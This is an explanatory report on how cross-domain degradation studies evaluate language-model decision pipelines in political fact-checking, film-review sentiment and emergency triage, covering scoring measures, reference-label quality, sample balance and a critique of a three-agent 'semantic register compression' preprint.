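# Safety evaluation of language models in fact-checking and medical triage: what cross-domain degradation studies can and cannot show

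## What a cross-domain evaluation of a decision pipeline is

In a cross-domain evaluation, researchers run one language-model system on tasks from several subject areas and compare the results. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce more text. The systems evaluated here use one to make decisions about text. A newsroom might use such a system to rate politicians' claims, a film site to sort reviews, and a hospital to suggest how soon a patient needs a doctor. The same model can do all three jobs with little more than a change of instructions, so it is natural to ask whether a weakness in one job also appears in the others.

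A decision pipeline is any sequence of steps, at least one of them performed by a language model, that turns an input text into a decision or a label. It may have a single step, or it may chain together several models, or one model under several sets of instructions, with the text from each step passed to the next. A domain is a subject area with its own inputs, labels and consequences, such as political fact-checking or emergency triage. Evaluators score a pipeline by comparing its outputs with reference labels, which they treat as correct even though some may be mistaken. These labels may come from professional fact-checkers, paid readers or physicians.

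The labels in all three tasks above are ordinal, meaning that they have an order. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a standard set of film reviews with five labels, from very negative through neutral to very positive. They point out that a mistake matters more the further the predicted label is from the correct one. For example, labelling a "very positive" review "very negative" is a worse mistake than labelling it "positive".

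Degradation is a fall in some measured quality of the output between a reference condition and a changed one. In the same study, Wang and colleagues gave ten models 200 film-review sentences to label, along with 25 worked examples. The worked examples came before the sentence in the reference condition and after it in the changed condition. For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points, although the content of the prompt was the same. Researchers can also compare conditions other than two versions of a prompt, such as the text that enters and the text that leaves one step of a multi-step pipeline.

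A cross-domain study applies the same system, or the same change, in two or more domains and compares the results. *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) tests a three-agent pipeline on political claims, film reviews and triage notes. Testing on more than one set of texts is useful because losses vary even within a single field. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical recommendations, rewriting patients' messages in colourful language reduced the performance of the model Qwen by 19.6 percentage points on one dataset and 14.4 on another.

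### Three items through one pipeline

The table below shows one invented item from each domain passing through a two-step pipeline. The first step receives the input and writes a short assessment. The second step receives only the assessment and picks a label. The political scale has six verdicts: pants-fire, false, barely-true, half-true, mostly-true and true. The triage scale is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

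| | Political claim | Film review | Triage note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | "Our city has lost half its police officers since 2019." | "A slow first hour, then one of the best endings of the year." | "Man, 58. Crushing chest pain for 40 minutes. Pale, sweating." |
| Intermediate text | The claim gives a specific figure without a source. Staffing has changed, but the extent is open to interpretation. | The review balances criticism of the pacing with praise for the ending. | The patient reports recent chest discomfort with accompanying symptoms. Further assessment is advisable. |
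| Pipeline's label | half-true | neutral | ESI 3 |
| Reference label | false | positive | ESI 2 |
| Error | two steps too favourable | one step too negative | one level, not urgent enough |

Each intermediate text reads like the work of a careful assistant, but "crushing" pain has become "discomfort", and the pallor and sweating have become "accompanying symptoms". The second step never receives the original note, so it cannot recover those details. If the pipeline passed the note along with the assessment, the same rewriting might do no harm.

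The rewriting may not have caused the error, though, because the second step might have chosen ESI 3 from the original note too. To find out, an evaluator would have to run that step directly on the note and compare the two answers. Even then, one item is weak evidence, since the note may be ambiguous, the reference label debatable, or the error a matter of chance. Evaluations therefore use dozens or thousands of items and count the errors.

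### Counting the errors

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of items on which the pipeline's label equals the reference label. A confusion matrix gives more detail. It has a row for each reference label and a column for each label the pipeline can give, and each cell holds the number of items with that combination. Here is one for 100 invented triage notes, limited to the three middle levels of the scale.

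| Reference label | Pipeline: ESI 2 | Pipeline: ESI 3 | Pipeline: ESI 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESI 2 | 11 | 7 | 2 | 20 |
| ESI 3 | 4 | 44 | 2 | 50 |
| ESI 4 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 15 | 61 | 24 | 100 |

The correct answers, 11, 44 and 20, lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and give an accuracy of 75%. All other cells are errors. Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic (2026), in *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, define over-triage as a lower ESI number than the physician's and under-triage as a higher one. The two are easy to mix up because a low number means high urgency. By this definition, the eleven patients above the diagonal are under-triaged and the fourteen below it are over-triaged. The column totals show that the pipeline puts 61 patients at level 3, where only 50 belong, so its answers drift towards the middle of the scale.

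Suppose a second pipeline made the mirror image of these errors, with the same number of correct answers at each level. Its accuracy would also be 75%, but it would under-triage fourteen patients and over-triage eleven. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) links under-triage to delayed care and higher mortality, and over-triage to possible overuse of resources.

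A system can also have fairly high accuracy without being useful. Sax and colleagues examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in California, and staff had assigned level 3 to 61.4% of the visits. A program that assigned level 3 to every patient would therefore be 61.4% accurate against the staff's labels, but it would miss all of the roughly 963,000 visits that staff had placed at levels 1 and 2.

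Real systems show the same split in a less extreme form. Aygun and colleagues compared triage by nurses and two chatbots with physicians' ratings of 1,505 children at a Turkish hospital. One chatbot, Grok 3, was less accurate overall than the nurses (47.0% against 53.1%), but it recognised 126 of the 129 children whom the physicians considered critical, while the nurses recognised 48. Grok 3 also over-triaged 36.3% of all the children.

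Several measures account for the size of an error. Wang and colleagues report mean absolute error beside accuracy. It is the average number of levels between the pipeline's label and the reference label. In the invented table, 23 patients are off by one level and two are off by two, so the mean absolute error is 27/100, or 0.27. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) instead uses quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. It penalises each error by the square of its distance, so confusing level 1 with level 5 carries sixteen times the penalty of confusing two neighbouring levels. Neither measure distinguishes over-triage from under-triage, so the matrix is still needed.

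*From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 46 papers on language technology for emergency departments, five of them on triage. It finds that researchers almost always score triage levels as if the levels had no order, so the resulting accuracies do not distinguish a small misclassification from a dangerous one.

### Why film reviews appear beside emergencies

In sentiment analysis, the task of grading the opinion in a text, a mistake such as taking a lukewarm review for a hostile one does nobody direct harm. Researchers include the task alongside fact-checking and triage mostly because its data are easy to obtain. *Fine-grained Sentiment Classification using BERT* (2019) describes the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as a public collection of 11,855 one-sentence film reviews, each already labelled by at least three people, so researchers don't have to recruit physicians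 or ask a hospital for patient records. The version with five labels, SST-5, also suits a comparison with triage because both scales have five ordered levels. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) lists it among the sets on which researchers routinely test language models, so new results can be compared with older ones.

The more interesting use of a cross-domain evaluation is as a comparison. Suppose a rewriting step blurs the differences between triage levels. The model may handle medical language badly, or the rewriting may blur any text. If the same step also blurs film reviews, an explanation based on medicine alone becomes less plausible. If it leaves the reviews clear, that explanation becomes only slightly more plausible, because reviews and triage notes also differ in length, vocabulary and the clarity of their labels, and any of these could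 produce the contrast.

Familiar benchmarks also have a drawback. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many models may have trained on data from the benchmarks used to test them. The film reviews have been public since 2013, so a model may do well on them partly because it saw them in training. A hospital's private records are less likely to have been in the training data.

The comparison does not measure the harm that errors cause. Accuracy and percentage loss count a misread film review and a missed heart attack equally, so harm has to be assessed separately. A larger loss on film reviews than on triage notes does not make the system more dangerous to use on film reviews, and a small loss on triage notes does not by itself show that the system is safe to use there.

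### Worse here, worse in general, unsafe

Reports of degradation tend not to separate three claims: that the system got worse on the items tested, with the model, instructions and measure used; that it gets worse in general, even on items, models or domains that nobody tested; and that it is unsafe. Fernandez covers all three in the abstract's closing sentence, calling the effect "measurable and generalizable", with "implications for safety evaluation in high-stakes domains". Each claim may be true, but they need different evidence.

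"Worse here" is the most modest claim, but it still takes some work to establish. Language models usually run with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different labels. When Wang and colleagues ran identical prompts twice with this randomness, the share of labels that changed ranged from none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 16% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Reversing the numbering of the labels changed 21% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers, which a statistical test could not clearly distinguish from the 16% that changed between identical runs. Without the repeated run, a reader might have attributed all 21% to the numbering.

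Claiming that a pipeline is "worse in general" adds uncertainty about which items happened to be in the test. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If a pipeline labels 40 of 50 notes correctly, its accuracy on those notes is exactly 80%. If the notes are a random sample from a much larger pile, the usual formula gives a margin of about eleven points either way for its accuracy on the pile. Two systems can therefore differ clearly on the test but not in general, and NIST reports that this happens with some pairs of current models.

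That margin covers only further notes of the same kind, and results on other kinds can differ by more. In *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026), an automatic search improved a triage pipeline on one set of vignettes, which are written patient cases made for testing, but a second set showed that the specialisation had a drawback. Both sets were about triage. Moving from film reviews to triage, or from either to some fourth domain, is a bigger change, and a larger sample of film reviews would not make it smaller.

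Calling a pipeline unsafe is a claim about consequences, and degradation is neither necessary nor sufficient to make it true. A pipeline that misses the same heart attacks before and after a change has not degraded, but it is still dangerous. A change that makes a pipeline more cautious may lower its accuracy while helping it catch more critical patients. Judging safety from a score requires knowing which errors occur, how often the affected kinds of patients arrive, whether a nurse would catch the error, and what a delay would do to the patient. Evidence on these points is thin. Srirag and colleagues found that none of the 46 papers they reviewed reported clinical use of a system within an emergency department's workflow.

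Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that researchers cannot fill the gaps just by collecting a sound study for each link, because good evidence for each of two links does not add up to good evidence for the chain. One study might show that a pipeline under-triages synthetic notes, and another that nurses correct most of a program's errors in a real hospital. If the nurses saw a different program or different kinds of errors, the second study does not show whether nurses would correct the errors found in the first. Reynolds asks evaluators to check that the system, population, conditions, outcome and period match each time they connect two links.

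Reynolds's test allows for the fact that no study can cover every later use and that people have to decide on incomplete evidence, because how much support a step needs depends on how someone wants to use it. A modest loss on 50 notes may be ample reason to run a larger test, but far too little to declare a system safe or unsafe for patients. The rest of this report examines the steps from "worse here" to "worse in general" and then to "unsafe", starting with the reference labels on which every score depends.

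## Where the correct answers come from

The reference label for a political claim is the verdict of journalists who investigated it. For a film review, it is the average impression of a few paid readers. For an emergency patient, it is usually the triage level a nurse chose soon after the patient arrived, before any test results came back. All of these labels can be wrong or debatable, but in different ways.

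### Political claims

Fernandez takes political claims from LIAR, a public dataset of 12,836 claims that William Yang Wang released in 2017. The claims and their labels come from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site. A PolitiFact reporter researches a claim and proposes one of six verdicts, and a panel of editors votes on it.

PolitiFact assigns its verdicts carefully, but the lines between neighbouring verdicts are matters of judgement. By its definitions, a half-true claim is partly accurate but leaves out important details, while a barely-true claim (now called "mostly false") contains some truth but ignores critical facts. Two editors can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an omission was important or critical. False and pants-fire claims are both inaccurate, and differ only in that a pants-fire claim is also ridiculous. A model that confuses the two has correctly classified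 the claim as inaccurate, but its answer is still scored as an error.

A bigger problem is that LIAR gives each claim with some background, such as the speaker's name and party, but without the documents or interviews behind the reporter's verdict. To check the invented claim from the previous section, "Our city has lost half its police officers since 2019," a reporter would ask the city for its staffing figures. A model that receives only the sentence and has no search tool must rely on what it learned in training or guess from the wording. Half-true is a sensible guess for such a model, because a label near the middle of the scale is never far from the correct one.

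Low accuracy on LIAR doesn't show that a model reasons badly about evidence, because it was given none. High accuracy would also be hard to interpret, because PolitiFact's verdicts have been on the web for years and a model may have learned them.

### Film reviews

The labels in SST-5 are based on readers' impressions of sentences. Richard Socher and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2013, paid online workers to rate each sentence on a slider from very negative to very positive. They averaged each sentence's ratings into a score between 0 and 1, then divided that scale into five equal bands, one for each label. Neutral, for example, covers scores above 0.4 and up to 0.6.

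When a continuous scale is divided into bands, a small change in one rating can change the label. Suppose three readers rate "A slow first hour, then one of the best endings of the year" at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. The average is 0.62, so the label is positive. If the third reader had stopped the slider at 0.65, the average would have been 0.58 and the label neutral.

Averages also hide disagreement. Ratings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 produce the same neutral label as three ratings of 0.5, even though the first three readers disagreed about their sentence. If a model labels that sentence positive, its answer matches the opinion of one of those readers. New evidence can overturn a fact-checker's verdict, but no further research could show that this reader was mistaken.

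### The four questions of emergency triage

Triage levels follow a written procedure. Sax and colleagues report that over 70% of US emergency departments use the ESI. A nurse works through four questions in order and stops as soon as one of them settles the level:

1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, the patient is level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, hard to rouse, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
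3. How many different types of resource will the patient need? A patient who needs none is level 5, and a patient who needs one is level 4. If the answer is two or more, the nurse goes on to the last question.
4. Are the vital signs in the danger zone? For an adult, this means a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or an oxygen saturation below 92%. If so, the nurse considers moving the patient up to level 2. Otherwise the patient is level 3.

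Laboratory tests, electrocardiograms, X-rays, scans, intravenous fluids and injected medicines count as "resources", but tablets, crutches and simple wound care do not. The nurse counts types of resource, so five different blood tests count as one.

The invented patient from the previous section was 58, pale and sweating, with crushing chest pain. He doesn't need help to breathe, so the nurse moves on to the second question, which separates level 2 from the less urgent levels. A possible heart attack is clearly a high-risk situation, so he is level 2. The pipeline's rewrite reduced his description to "recent chest discomfort with accompanying symptoms". Without the lost details, a nurse might answer no to the second question, then count an electrocardiogram and blood tests, find no alarming vital signs, and arrive at level 3.

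The procedure also means that the five levels measure different things. Levels 1 and 2 reflect danger to the patient, while levels 3 to 5 mostly predict how much work the patient will create. A level 3 patient seems stable but will need several kinds of test or treatment. Level 3 is therefore not equivalent to a neutral review or a half-true claim, even though all three sit near the middle of their scales.

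### What nurses' levels are worth

One large public source of real triage levels is MIMIC-IV-ED, a set of anonymised records from the emergency department of one Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. According to *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), the triage table holds the ESI level, the patient's complaint in free text, the vital signs and a pain score. In *Benchmarking Emergency Department Triage Prediction Models with Machine Learning*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2021) prepared 441,437 adult visits from these records, each with a level set by a registered nurse, for testing prediction models.

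Xie and colleagues' counts show that the triage levels are strongly related to patient outcomes. They call an outcome critical if the patient died in hospital or moved to intensive care within 12 hours. This happened to 35% of the patients at level 1, 9.6% at level 2 and 1.3% at level 3. At level 4 it happened to 11 patients out of 30,160, and at level 5 to none. But level 3 is so common that 12% of all the patients with a critical outcome had been at level 3 or 4.

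A model that works from these records also has less information than the nurse did. Xie and colleagues point out that the dataset has no neurological measurements, such as a coma score. A nurse can see that a patient is confused, which is enough to assign level 2, but a model can't detect the confusion if the written complaint doesn't mention it.

Checking whether the nurses were right requires a separate standard, which Sax and colleagues based on the care patients later received. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses listed treatments that indicate critical illness and wrote rules for each triage level. For example, if a patient at level 3 later needed a critical treatment, the visit counts as under-triaged. If a patient at level 2 or 3 used fewer than two resources, it counts as over-triaged. Clinicians then reviewed 200 records without seeing the answers from the program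 that applies these rules, and agreed with it on 96%.

The rules classed 32.2% of the 5.3 million California visits as mistriaged, with 3.3% under-triaged and 28.9% over-triaged. Nurses had given level 1 or 2 to only 65.9% of the patients who turned out to need critical treatment. Sax and colleagues considered only about a third of the under-triage clinically meaningful. Among the patients who needed life-saving treatment within an hour, nurses had rated 60.9% too low, but had put most of these at level 2, which is still near the front of the queue.

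The 32.2% figure does not measure how often nurses misapply the ESI, because the standard assumes the nurse knew what care the patient would need, which nobody knows when the patient arrives. The standard also depends on what physicians chose to order, and Sax and colleagues note that physicians can differ twofold in their use of resources. It can also conflict with the ESI itself. A patient with a sudden, severe headache belongs at level 2 because the cause might be a bleed. If a scan then rules out a bleed and the patient goes home, the visit counts as over-triaged because the patient used only one resource. Earlier studies that defined mistriage differently found rates from 12% to 45%.

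Still, the errors are too frequent to ignore, and they aren't random. After adjustment for other factors, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of under-triage than White patients. If researchers score a model against the levels nurses assigned, it will score higher for repeating these errors than for rating the same patients correctly.

### Written cases and synthetic records

Clinicians can avoid some of these problems by writing the cases themselves. They choose a triage level for each vignette and include the details that justify it. The resulting cases are less realistic, because a patient whose every detail points to one level is easier to triage than most people in a waiting room. Physicians also set the levels for the ChatGPT Health test described in a later section.

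People often miss the exact Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, even on written cases. An article from INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, cites a human accuracy of 59% on exact ESI levels and reports 56% for a language model.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much more flattering figure in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*. They used language models to turn triage cases with known levels into conversations between a nurse and a patient, and asked three expert clinicians to triage 50 of them. The clinicians' agreement with the reference levels, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was between 0.887 and 0.943, where 1 is perfect. This measure penalises small errors only lightly. If answers are spread evenly over five levels, two unrelated sets of ratings have an average squared distance of 4, so a kappa of 0.887 corresponds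 to an average squared distance of 4 × (1 − 0.887), or about 0.45. If every disagreement was by a single level, the clinician with that kappa disagreed with the reference on about 23 of the 50 cases, and the clinician with a kappa of 0.943 disagreed on about 11. The high kappa shows that the clinicians' answers were rarely far off, but it is compatible with an exact accuracy not far from 59%.

Language models now write many test cases from scratch. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) describes two ways to label such text. In one, the developer chooses the label first and asks a model to write a text that matches it. In the other, a model writes the text first, and a second model or a panel of models then labels it.

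If the label comes before the text, it reliably records what the text was supposed to describe, but the text may not match it. The text can also make the label too easy to guess. A model asked for a level 1 patient may use the same few dramatic phrases each time, and another model can then pick the right level from the phrasing alone. Labels added afterwards avoid this problem, but they are only as accurate as the models that assign them. Apartsin and Aperstein found that most studies in the field test their systems on more synthetic text, so these weaknesses can easily go unnoticed.

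In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) generated triage conversations from 4,041 visits in MIMIC-IV-ED. They hid the recorded ESI level from the models that played the nurse and the patient, so the wording could not be tailored to the label. The label still comes from a nurse who met the patient, so it includes any mistakes that nurse made.

Fernandez's triage cases come from Triagegeist, which Fernandez describes as a synthetic dataset without citing a source or explaining how the complaints were written or the triage levels set. The data appear to come from a $10,000 competition of the same name on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. In a blog post, *Triagegeist* (2026), one entrant describes 80,000 training records and 20,000 test records, each with vital signs, medical history and a free-text complaint. The entrant's program predicted the triage level with 99.95%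 accuracy on training records held back for checking. Another model's demonstration page, also headed *Triagegeist*, reports 99.96%.

Nobody could predict real nurses' decisions that well. Scores this high suggest that a nearly fixed rule links the levels to the other fields, or that the wording of the complaints reveals the levels. Wording may well matter, because 700 of the 826 inputs to the second model were counts of words and character sequences. But both models also had vital signs and medical history, so their scores do not show how well the complaint alone predicts the level. Under either explanation, the dataset contains very little of the ambiguity that makes triage hard. A pipeline that loses little on these cases might lose more on real notes, where the choice between two levels can depend on one word. Fernandez lists the synthetic data among the study's limitations.

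### How label errors cap a score

Wrong labels can make a system look less accurate than it is. Suppose the reference labels give the wrong triage level for 20 of 100 notes. A system that gives the correct level every time will match only the other 80 labels and score 80%, so it will appear to fail on one patient in five.

For less than perfect systems, let *a* be the system's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels. If the system's errors are unrelated to the label errors, then

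observed accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*em*

where *m* is the chance that the system and the label agree when both are wrong. With *e* at 20% and *m* at one half, a system that is truly 90% accurate scores 73%, and one that is 80% accurate scores 66%. A real loss of ten points therefore shows up as a loss of seven. With more label errors it would shrink further, which matters when researchers compare losses between domains whose labels differ in quality.

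In the California data, nurses' triage levels matched the outcome-based standard on 67.8% of visits. A system that matched that standard perfectly would therefore score 67.8% if graded against the nurses' levels.

The cap applies only to systems whose errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. A model trained on the same nurses' decisions can learn to repeat their mistakes and score above the cap. In the 100-note example, a model that copied the nurses exactly would score 100% but be right about only 80 patients. A score above the cap is therefore a reason to check for copying.

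Triage researchers can look up what happened to the patient, but for verdicts and film ratings, the usual way to estimate label error is to have a second person label the same items. If two people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on between 64% and 68% of items. They will agree more often if they share misconceptions, which will make the labels look more accurate than they are.

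### Equal numbers per label

Researchers also decide how many items of each kind to include. Fernandez uses balanced samples, with 50 items in each of the three domains, ten for each of five labels. LIAR has six labels, so Fernandez left out the claims labelled true. The pipeline could still answer "true", but that answer could never be correct.

Balancing a sample guarantees that every level gets tested. At the Boston hospital, only 0.3% of adult visits were at level 5, so seven out of eight random samples of 50 visits would contain no level 5 patients. But balancing also produces a mix of patients unlike that of any real hospital, as the table shows. The Boston shares come from Xie and colleagues, and the California shares follow from the counts in Sax and colleagues.

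| ESI level | Balanced sample | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 20% | 33.3% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 53.8% | 61.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 6.8% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

Accuracy depends heavily on this mix. The program from the previous section that puts every patient at level 3 scores 61% in California, but would score 54% in Boston and 20% on the balanced sample. A hypothetical system that is right about 90% of patients at levels 1 and 5, 80% at levels 2 and 4, and 50% at level 3 would score 78% on the balanced sample, 64% in Boston and 62% in California. Balanced samples therefore make a system that leans towards level 3 look worse than it would in use, and one that often gets level 3 patients wrong look better. The mix also affects how much harm a given error rate does, which has to be calculated separately.

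The real mix is harder to estimate for political claims. PolitiFact's journalists choose claims that people might doubt, so even the full LIAR dataset is not a random sample of what politicians say. If a newsroom ran every sentence of a speech through a pipeline, a much larger share of the statements would be undisputed than in LIAR.

If researchers know the mix of triage levels in the place where a system will be used, they can correct for it by multiplying the accuracy at each level by that level's share of patients and adding the results. With only ten cases per level, the correction is very rough. A system that gets five of ten level 3 patients right has an estimated accuracy of 50% at that level, with a margin of about 31 points either way. In California, that estimate would have more than 60% of the weight in the corrected score.

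## A three-agent pipeline tested on claims, reviews and triage notes

Fernandez, an independent researcher, uses reference labels mainly to sort texts into groups, rather than to mark a system's answers right or wrong as most evaluations do. He then measures how far apart the groups are before and after a language model rewrites the texts. When the groups move closer together, Fernandez calls the change "semantic register compression". A register is a style of language suited to a particular use, such as a campaign speech or an official assessment. If a model turns slogans, reviews and patients' complaints into the same measured prose, the differences between them may shrink, and a later step that relies on those differences may assign the wrong label.

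Fernandez posted the paper online as a preprint in July 2026, without waiting for peer review. A second version changed the results for two of the three domains so much that readers have to compare the two versions.

### The Collector, the Evaluator and the Decider

The pipeline runs three agents in sequence, each a language model with its own instructions. The Collector reads the original text and prepares material for the Evaluator. The Evaluator writes an assessment of that material, and in the baseline its prompt includes an instruction to be critical. The Decider reads the assessment and picks one label from the scale.

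The Decider never sees the original claim, review or complaint, so anything it knows about the item must have come through the Evaluator. This arrangement also resembles real systems. According to *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), a study of how agents hand over work, later agents often work from documents that earlier agents produced rather than from the full context.

### How compression is calculated

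An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, which can be treated as the position of a point in a space with many dimensions. Fernandez uses a sentence transformer, a model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. Averaging the embeddings of all the texts that share a reference label gives one mean point for that label. The inter-label separation, *S*, is the average distance between these mean points:

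*S* = [2 / (*K*(*K* − 1))] × Σ *d*(*m*ⱼ, *m*ₖ), summed over all pairs of labels with *j* < *k*

Here *K* is the number of labels, *m*ⱼ and *m*ₖ are the mean points of two labels, and *d* is the distance between them. Five labels make ten pairs, so *S* is the sum of ten distances divided by ten. Compression is the percentage by which *S* falls between the input and the Evaluator's text:

compression = (1 − *S*(Evaluator) / *S*(input)) × 100%

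Suppose there are three labels, and their mean points lie 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 apart. The separation is 0.5. If the Evaluator's rewriting reduces the distances to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the separation falls to 0.4 and the compression is 20%. If the distances grow, the compression is negative.

This calculation doesn't use the labels that the Decider picks, so a pipeline could lose 40% of its separation and still label every item correctly, or lose none and label every item wrongly. It doesn't use the order of the labels either, so a fall of 0.1 in the distance between ESI 1 and ESI 5 counts the same as a fall of 0.1 between ESI 2 and ESI 3. The next section examines whether a smaller separation means that the text has lost information.

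### No favourable verdicts

Fernandez first ran the baseline on the balanced sample of 50 LIAR claims, using three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano), which OpenAI had released in April 2025. None of the models answered "mostly-true" or "true", and their answers clustered around "half-true".

This means all ten claims PolitiFact had rated mostly-true received a harsher label, so none of the models can have been more than 80% accurate. Fernandez then repeated the baseline on 500 claims, ten times as many, and found the same clustering, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

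A larger sample doesn't show what causes the clustering, though. Half-true is the safe guess on LIAR with or without an Evaluator, and a prompt that asks for criticism also steers the model away from favourable verdicts. Fernandez gives no figures for a single-agent baseline, in which one model labels the claims directly.

### Changing the Evaluator's instructions

Fernandez next compared five kinds of Evaluator on the political claims: critical, balanced, numerical, credibility-seeking, and a "passthrough" that hands the text on unchanged. In the first version of the paper, the separation of the input was 0.4345. It stayed at about 0.44 with the passthrough and 0.43 with the credibility-seeking Evaluator, but fell to between 0.25 and 0.31 with the other three. Fernandez concludes that the compression comes from how the Evaluator transforms the text, not from the extra step in the pipeline.

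The passthrough supports this less than it seems to, because unchanged text keeps the same embedding and its separation could hardly have fallen. An Evaluator that paraphrased each claim without judging it would be a better control, because it would show how much separation rewriting alone removes. Fernandez lists style-controlled paraphrasing as future work and accepts that changes in style, length and shared vocabulary may account for part of the compression. The credibility-seeking Evaluator helps a little, because it also rewrites the claims but barely changed their separation, which shows that rewriting does not always cause compression.

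The credibility-seeking result also gives the clearest reason not to use the score as a measure of quality. In the first version, this Evaluator reduced the separation by only about 1%, but the Decider then labelled 42% of the claims mostly-true. Only 20% of the claims in a balanced sample carry that label, so at least 22% of all the answers must have been wrong. In the second version, the separation rose above that of the input, and the answers still shifted towards mostly-true. A developer who chose between Evaluators by compression alone would have picked this one over the critical one and built a fact-checker that labels too many claims mostly-true. Fernandez recognises the problem and treats compression and bias towards particular labels as separate effects.

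In another experiment, Fernandez wrote a series of 20 Evaluator prompts of increasing strength. If criticism pushed the labels together, this compression should rise steadily along the series. In the first version, Fernandez describes it as levelling off at the stronger settings. In the second, balanced prompts produce the most compression, while the most critical ones produce a moderate amount that varies irregularly. Without repeated runs, it's hard to tell whether the prompts' wording or chance causes that irregularity. Either way, the results don't support a simple rule that harsher prompts do more damage.

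The content of the prompt may matter more than its tone. In a regression in the first version, three features of the prompts accounted for 78% of the variation in compression, and prompts with "operational constraints" (specific requirements for the assessment) tended to compress less. For triage, a specialised prompt with several such constraints reduced compression from 20.0% to 4.7%. Fernandez therefore advises developers to ask for the evidence on each side, any missing context, and the criterion that separates one label from its neighbour, rather than for a broad critique. The advice is sensible and easy to follow, but the support for it is a better separation score, and the credibility-seeking Evaluator also had a good one.

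### The three domains in versions 1 and 2

To compare the domains, Fernandez ran the balanced samples from all three through the pipeline with the same Evaluator prompt. The table shows the separations from version 1 and the compression from both versions.

| Domain | Input separation (version 1) | Evaluator separation (version 1) | Compression (version 1) | Compression (version 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
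| Political claims | 0.4345 | 0.2534 | 41.7% | 10.3% |
| Film reviews | 0.4165 | 0.3032 | 27.2% | 28.2% |
| Triage notes | 0.4433 | 0.3545 | 20.0% | 9.1% |

The version 1 percentages follow correctly from its separations. If the input separations stayed the same, the version 2 percentages correspond to Evaluator separations of about 0.39 for claims, 0.30 for reviews and 0.40 for triage notes.

Between the two versions, compression fell by three quarters on political claims and by more than half on triage notes, but hardly changed on film reviews. The order of the domains also changed. In version 1, claims lost the most separation, about twice as much as triage notes. In version 2, reviews lost by far the most, and claims and triage notes were only 1.2 percentage points apart. A later section discusses Fernandez's explanations for the version 1 order. In both versions, separation fell in all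 three domains, and it fell least for triage notes.

Fernandez says the reason for the change is that the original prompts were in Italian, while the data were in English. This could well matter, because a model given Italian instructions may write its assessment in Italian, and a sentence transformer trained mainly on English might place all Italian texts close together regardless of their content. The formula would count that as compression, even if an Italian reader could easily tell the texts apart.

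It is harder to explain why the language of the prompt would affect claims so much and reviews hardly at all, when both went through the same Evaluator prompt. Perhaps the model answered in Italian more often in one domain than in another, or other details changed between the versions. Running the same items several times with the prompt in each language would show whether the language caused the difference. Until someone does this, the revision is evidence about the method, because a choice unrelated to politics or medicine may have changed the measured loss on political claims by a factor of four.

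The most common triage answer also changed, from ESI 2 in version 1 to ESI 3 in version 2. In version 1, Fernandez describes the answers in all three domains as concentrating on "central or moderate categories". That fits the film reviews, about 56% of which came out as neutral, but not the triage notes, because ESI 2 is the second most urgent level. A lean towards ESI 2 risks over-triage, while a lean towards ESI 3 risks under-triage. Fernandez's figures don't show which patients received these labels, so they can't show how often either error occurred.

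In the Kaggle data that Fernandez's cases appear to come from, the wording of a complaint alone nearly always determines the triage level. *Triagegeist* reports that 19,885 of the 20,000 test records had a complaint that also appeared in the training records, always with the same triage level. For those records, the entrant's program looked up the level. Before its final refinement, the program made about 39 errors on 80,000 training records, all on variants of one complaint, acute angle closure glaucoma, an eye emergency that the dataset places sometimes at level 1 and sometimes at level 2.

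When Fernandez's pipeline mislabels such a note, the cause is rarely that the complaint could belong to two levels. The dataset may still be the cause, because its fixed level for a complaint may not be the one a nurse would choose, and a model that has never seen the training records must rely on general medical knowledge.

### What the published figures leave open

Fernandez reports neither accuracy nor a confusion matrix for any domain, but the share of items given each label limits how high accuracy could be. In a balanced sample with five labels, each label is correct for 20% of the items. If the pipeline gives one label to a share *p* of the items, at least *p* − 20% of its answers are wrong. Version 1 labelled about 56% of film reviews neutral, so its accuracy on reviews was at most about 64%. The pipeline labelled 36% of triage notes ESI 2, so its accuracy on triage was at most 84%.

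The triage figures provide no matching floor. They are equally compatible with an accuracy of 84%, which would be remarkably good by the standards of the previous section, and 20%, which is what random guessing would achieve. A reader therefore can't tell whether the domain with the least compression also had the fewest mistakes.

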